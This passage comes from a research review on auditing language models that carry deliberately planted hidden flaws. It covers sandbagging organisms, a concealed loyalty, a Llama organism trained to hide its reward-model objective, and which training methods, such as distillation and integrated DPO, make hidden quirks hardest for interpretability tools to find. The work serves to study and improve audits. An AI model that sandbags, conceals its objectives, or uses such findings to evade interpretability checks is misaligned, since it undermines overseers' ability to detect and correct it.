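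$$-p(\text{chat} + B) \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{best}} \;\le\; 1 - p(\text{chat} + B).$$

When the black-box rate is zero, $\Delta_{\text{best}}$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so interpretability could succeed every time or fail completely. The study also left out the scaffolded tools that did best in AuditBench, so a better black-box tool might have found the loyalty. The study does show that auditors without inside knowledge need something beyond the methods it tested, which could be interpretability or access to the training data.

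The sandbagging game provides more direct evidence because the auditors used probes on the same models on which their black-box methods had failed. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they missed Oak and falsely flagged benign models. The evidence therefore supports interpretability for only one of the two sandbaggers, and the auditors did not act on that warning until training confirmed it. AuditBench's investigator agent often failed to turn good evidence into a correct answer, and the auditors' experience in the sandbagging game suggests that people can have the same problem.

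For the loyalty models, a fair test would give some blind auditors a white-box tool and others a scaffolded black-box tool, and tell neither group about A. It should also include the original Qwen models, so that a tool that makes every model look disloyal would score badly.

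## How an organism's training changes what interpretability finds

Researchers can plant the same flaw in a model in many ways. Recent studies suggest that the training method greatly affects whether a tool finds the flaw, even when the finished models behave alike. If so, a tool's success or failure on a single organism, such as the Claude or Llama one, is weak evidence of how it would do on others. Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about whether more realistic organisms are harder to interpret comes from differences in how researchers used the tools.

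### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) covers 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others gave harmful advice, kept a word secret, or had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Minder and colleagues could often identify the subject of the training by comparing the activations of an organism and its original model on random web pages.

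They looked at the middle layer and the first five tokens of each page. At a given position on page $i$, the difference between the two models' activations is

$$\delta_i = b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $b$ is the average shift that fine-tuning causes on any page and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to that page. Averaging over 10,000 independent pages leaves $b$ in place and shrinks the page-specific part to about a hundredth of its usual size.

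Two related methods, the logit lens and Patchscope, were used to turn $b$ into words. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, then records which word comes out. For an organism with false beliefs about baking, the words included "Culinary", although the web pages were not about food. When steered with $b$ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism wrote about how to bake a cake.

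An agent that received these results and could also chat with the models did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This gain over plain chat, $\Delta_{\text{chat}}$, is large, but simple prompting is a weak baseline. AuditBench suggests that a scaffolded black-box tool would have narrowed the gap.

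Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by favouring baking-related text at every token, and the data contains no pages about football, for example, where this would make its predictions worse. When they removed the shift, the organisms did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

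White-box tools could do very well on narrowly trained organisms and still fail on the models that auditors care about. The method reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data, and in a narrowly trained organism that subject is the flaw. A company trains its chatbot on thousands of subjects, so a constant shift would mostly reflect chat in general. A goal that the chatbot picked up during training might leave no such trace.

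### One quirk, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this worry by planting the same quirks in many ways. They built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The quirks were harmless: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

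Szablewski and colleagues use seven training methods, six of which start from a finished chatbot. Those six are synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), transcript distillation (TD) and direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the quirk during the chatbot's normal preference training. OLMo's developers published the 378,301 answer pairs they used for that stage, and Szablewski and colleagues changed or added fewer than 2.5% of them. Integrated DPO is closer to how a flaw might get into a real model by accident.

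#### Matching the behaviour

A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to catch with any tool, so a fair comparison of training methods needs models that show the quirk about equally often. AuditBench reported different results for different training methods but did not control for this. Szablewski and colleagues measured each organism's quirk expression rate, the share of its answers that show the quirk on prompts meant to trigger it. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until organisms trained to have the same quirk had similar rates.

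| Quirk | Original OLMo | Trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23–31% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 75–81% |

The organisms also had to behave normally outside their quirks. On general prompts, they showed their quirks in only 0.14% of answers on average. A language model could rarely guess the quirk from their answers to unrelated prompts. The submarine organisms trained with SDF were the exception, so Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

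Matching only partly removes an obvious confounder. The rate records only whether an answer shows the quirk, so a passing mention of a submarine counts as much as three paragraphs about submarines. The match is also loose for Italian food, where the highest rate is more than one and a half times the lowest.

#### Large differences at equal behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers in how a model represents things. In the main tests, they applied all four to the difference between an organism's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint.

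Interpretability scores varied widely among organisms that behaved almost identically. The logit lens put 68.7% of its probability on submarine-related words for the organism trained with TD without unrelated data, but 3.4% for the one trained with integrated DPO, which mentioned submarines slightly more often. Integrated DPO gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for every quirk and both base models.

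The other methods did not rank consistently. A method that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard to read, and some rankings changed between OLMo and Gemma. Rebuilding the submarine organisms from newly generated training examples also generally made the quirk harder to read at the same expression rate. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences are probably not just chance variation in training, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

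Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but the need to match the organisms' behaviour may explain part of the difference. An organism may need more training to show its quirk equally often if half of its data is unrelated. The OLMo cake organism trained with mixed DPO saw about 6,750 examples of the quirk, and the unmixed one saw 2,688. Mixing could weaken the trace each example leaves, while the extra examples strengthen it again.

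#### Organisms trained on other organisms' answers

The organisms that were hardest to interpret came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer prompts related to its quirk, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on those answers. They switched base models because preferences can transfer between models with the same base even through unrelated data, as they did through the cat-loving organism's numbers.

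| Organisms | Accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distilled from other trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Distilled from TD organisms | 28.9% |
| Distilled from SDF organisms | 21.7% |
| Distilled from DPO organisms | 5.6% |

Distilled organisms showed their quirks about as often as the organisms they were distilled from. The researchers suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data is stylistically odd. A distilled organism is instead trained only on another chatbot's usual answers, some of which happen to contain the quirk.

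Training an organism to copy a chatbot's answers does not by itself make its quirk hard to find, however. Activation oracles did well on organisms distilled from models that had only followed an instruction to show the quirk. Some of these organisms also showed their quirks more often outside the intended subject, which may have made the quirks easier to detect.

Distillation also takes little compute. Each integrated DPO run took about four hours on four high-end chips, while a typical run on a finished chatbot took half an hour on one. Anyone who wants a harder test for a white-box tool can therefore build one without access to a developer's full training data.

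These percentages are not success rates for full audits. For the oracle scores, a language model named a quirk from descriptions of activations, without talking to the organism. An auditor who could talk to it might discover the preference for Italian food by repeatedly asking for dinner ideas, regardless of how the organism had learned it. Distillation would reduce interpretability's advantage if it made activations harder to read but left conversation as revealing as before. However, the experiment measured only how well activations could be read.

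### Sparse autoencoders and reference models

Szablewski and colleagues also applied a public SAE to twelve of the Gemma organisms. For each organism, they took the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most on general prompts, up to 150, and a judge who knew the quirk counted how many had labels relevant to it. To see how often irrelevant features would be counted as relevant, they had the judge for each quirk score organisms with a different quirk. They set a noise threshold that about 5% of these mismatched scores should exceed.

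One of the twelve organisms exceeded it, with 6.2% relevant features against a threshold of 5.7%. If the SAE had detected nothing and the twelve scores were independent, the chance of at least one exceeding it would still have been

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

The result is therefore not evidence that the SAE found anything. It is consistent with the 2026 rerun of Anthropic's auditing game, in which an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help auditors.

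The SAE did better on prompts related to the trigger. On military prompts that did not mention submarines, all five submarine organisms exceeded the threshold. Only one of the seven Italian-food organisms did so on prompts about their own subject, and on only one of two measures. An auditor who already suspects the right subject might therefore learn something from an SAE. The result is also a reason to doubt tests, such as AuditBench's, that apply SAEs only to a fixed set of questions. But it covers one layer, one dictionary of 16,384 features and very small models, so it is weak evidence about Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 70B.

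Having a reference model to subtract usually mattered more. With activation oracles and the logit lens, scores were higher with a reference wherever the signal was above the noise. Raw activations represent everything about the text a model is processing, and subtracting the reference's activations leaves only what training changed. The logit-lens results often changed considerably when the reference was a model with ordinary preference training instead of the checkpoint from before preference training.

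Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real models have no natural reference to compare against. A developer would usually have earlier checkpoints, but the flaw might already be present in them, and an outside auditor may not get them. For the Llama organism, the reference is Meta's public model. Comparing the two is a legitimate use of white-box access, but it makes the audit easier than most audits of commercial models would be.

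### Organisms that training has damaged

Narrow training affects an organism's general behavior as well as its readability. In Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026), Daniel Tan and colleagues warned that many organisms no longer behave like plausible chatbots. They tested AuditBench models, models with trained-in personalities and models trained on harmful advice. Most had less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from, and many followed instructions less well, even when they did well on a standard knowledge test.

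Some of AuditBench's SDF organisms also repeated their training data unprompted. These were a set built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, not the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. Without a system prompt mentioning PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 completions still referred to this fictional assistant or its developer. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden quirk as a documented fact. Multiplying the three rates gives

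$$0.152 \times 0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 3\%.$$

At that rate, 100 independent prompts on random subjects would have about a 95% chance of giving the quirk away.

That would inflate the scores of black-box tools, just as constant shifts inflate those of white-box ones. A commenter on the post described a tool that generates many completions and picks out those to which the organism assigns much higher probability than a reference model does. It uses the models' output probabilities but not their activations. The commenter's team reported that auditors with this tool found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench runs on average, more than with any tool in the original benchmark. Narrow training may therefore raise the scores of both kinds of tool, and we can't tell from the traces alone whether it makes interpretability's advantage look larger or smaller.

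Other commenters thought "fried" was too strong. One, apparently an AuditBench developer, said the team had trained the Qwen models without their usual reasoning format, which probably caused much of the damage. Another argued that organisms built to be poetic or flattering will follow precise instructions less well, and that the loss of general knowledge was mostly small. These objections to the claim of general damage are reasonable, but they do not explain the leaked documents, which are the bigger problem for auditing games.

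In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed that builders check for such damage routinely. Besides showing the planted behaviour, an organism should stay close to its original model on four measures:

- general knowledge, using MMLU;
- chat quality, using MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions;
- naturalness of reasoning, meaning how hard it is to tell the organism's worked answers to maths problems from the original's;
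- naturalness of activations, meaning how few words related to the training appear with Minder and colleagues' method.

For reasoning, a judge sees examples from both models and guesses which one wrote a new answer. If it is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1 - d),\ 1\big).$$

Pure guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0.

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 organisms from Pando, a suite that Zhong and colleagues built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each organism gives yes/no advice on buying a car according to a hidden rule, such as approving only cars from 2010 or earlier. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the score for natural reasoning to 46.7%. The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because the judge recognised the organism's answers only about 77% of the time, when guessing would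 give 50%.

They retrained all 80 organisms with DPO on the same rules. The new versions applied their rules at least 95% of the time, and the judge could now recognise their reasoning only 53–58% of the time. Much of the damage therefore came from the training method and could be avoided while still planting the rule. Even the damaged Pando organisms' activations contained almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues had found, so an organism can write unnaturally and still look normal by that test.

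### Whether models closer to the original are easier to read

Wang and colleagues also reran two of the tools on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms. Organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens. After subtracting the average for each quirk, the rank correlation was 0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). The correlations for chat quality and natural reasoning were similar, at 0.61 and 0.58.

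Szablewski and colleagues found that the more realistic integrated training often gives the least readable organisms. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' measures, by which integrated DPO organisms should be among the easiest to read because the training does little damage.

Both patterns appear in Szablewski and colleagues' own data. The table gives the highest probability that the logit lens put on words related to submarines at any of three layers.

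| Training of the submarine organism | Quirk expression rate | With a reference model | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| TD, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| TD, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

Integrated DPO gives the least readable organism when a reference model is used and the most readable when it isn't, and the order of the other organisms also roughly reverses. The correlation of 0.76 applies only to the logit lens without a reference. With a reference it falls to 0.16, which is compatible with no relationship. Activation oracles show no significant relationship either way, and their estimated correlations are slightly negative.

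The column without a reference also contains very little signal. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, so most of the differences between organisms could be due to chance. Szablewski and colleagues place these scores at or below their noise threshold. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, the judge counted "rail", "defenders" and the fragment "/sub" as related to submarines, though "/sub" could easily come from computer code. Their list does not include the original OLMo, which might produce some of the same words.

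#### How much the training method explains

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training method accounts for most of the correlation. Nine of the 19 organisms were trained with DPO and ten with supervised training on documents or transcripts. A randomly chosen DPO organism outranked a randomly chosen supervised one 90% of the time on general knowledge and 96% on the logit lens.

We can estimate what this split alone would produce. If every DPO organism outranked every supervised one on both measures, with no relationship inside either group, the expected rank correlation would be 0.75. Because the separation was not perfect, the expected value is

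$$0.75 \times (2 \times 0.90 - 1) \times (2 \times 0.96 - 1) \approx 0.55.$$

So general knowledge can explain only a modest part of the 0.76 within each group. DPO may preserve organisms' knowledge but make them readable to this tool for some other reason.

#### Evidence from Pando

The Pando organisms provide better evidence that damage can make a model harder to interpret. An agent saw ten of an organism's decisions and a tool's output, then wrote a rule. A second language model used the rule to predict 90 more decisions. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality improved most with DPO. Together, changes in the four validation measures explained 25% of the variance in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

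In one organism, the hidden rule depended mostly on the make of the car. Before retraining, in four of five runs, the agent with the logit lens found a rule based on price alone, which predicted 56% of decisions. After retraining, the make appeared near the top of the lens's output in the cases where it mattered. In four of five runs, the agent then found a rule based on both make and price, which predicted 74–77% of decisions.

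Here the logit lens read activations from the questions on which the organism applied its rule, without a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues mostly looked for a quirk where it was not supposed to appear. Damage could plausibly have opposite effects in the two cases. It might blur the representation of a car's make while the model is using it, but also leave a general shift that stands out when an auditor subtracts the original model. If so, the logit lens may work better on a well-preserved organism when the auditor has found the right question, and comparison with a reference model may work better on a crudely trained one when the auditor has not. Neither study tested this directly.

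Only one other tool of the nine in the Pando test showed a significant relationship, and it was less robust. Such correlations can easily mislead, as an earlier version of the comparison shows. Among the original Pando organisms, general knowledge predicted success for nearly every tool, and even for an agent that saw only the ten decisions and so could not have benefited from the organism's knowledge. The correlation arose because simple rules were easier to guess and training them into an organism did less damage to its general knowledge.

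Comparing each organism with its retrained version mostly avoids this problem, but may not remove it entirely. Auditors already find the simplest rules before retraining, so their results on those rules can't improve.

#### Clinical biases in an 8B model

Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For example, one organism preferred low doses for Asian patients, another gave young patients aggressive treatment, and a third diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis. In total, 163 versions showed their bias reliably enough to audit.

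The relationship between damage and readability now depended on the bias. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For the age and gender biases, it revealed less in organisms with better chat quality (correlations −0.49 and −0.40). Models closer to the original were therefore not consistently easier or harder to read.

The value of white-box tools varied as much. All three that Wang and colleagues tried helped an agent identify the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made the agent worse at finding the age bias. In one case, a steered organism invented a prescription for lithium. The agent then investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

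Ordinary questioning worked best when organisms mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. They mentioned it in 79% of biased answers for race but only 9% for age. An auditor would therefore most want a white-box tool's help with the age bias, but steering made the audit of that bias worse.

### From small models to Llama 70B

The studies with the best control over training used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, while the Llama organism has 70 billion. Szablewski and colleagues say their base models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, and they studied only harmless quirks. A 1B model can learn to mention submarines, but it may not be able to pursue a goal such as pleasing reward models across dozens of unrelated tasks.

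There is little reason to expect their ranking of training methods to hold at 70B parameters, since it changed even between two models of about the same size. The broader finding that training affects readability is more likely to hold at that size. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and AuditBench's results on Llama 70B also varied sharply with the training method, although expression rates were not matched across methods.

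The Llama organism was trained on invented documents and then with two stages of DPO, which also differs from all of these recipes. The documents might leave an obvious trace, since they all concern the same fictional research on reward models, and the DPO stages might or might not hide it. None of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms was trained to conceal its quirk, so their results are not evidence about the effect of the Llama organism's concealment stage.

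The released adapters make this easy to test. Researchers could apply Minder and colleagues' method to random web pages after each of the three stages. If the results included words about reward models, a blind auditor could get the hardest part of the answer without asking the organism any questions. But this would probably work only because the training documents were so uniform.

A harder test would train a model from another family on the Llama organism's answers to ordinary requests. Researchers would match the two models on how often they exploit each bias, then give blind auditors the same tools for both. The new model might learn the biased behaviour without the hidden objective, so researchers would also have to check what it had learned before deciding which auditor answers count as correct. If white-box tools worked much less well on the new model while questioning worked as well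 as before, the tools' success on the original would have depended on traces of its training.
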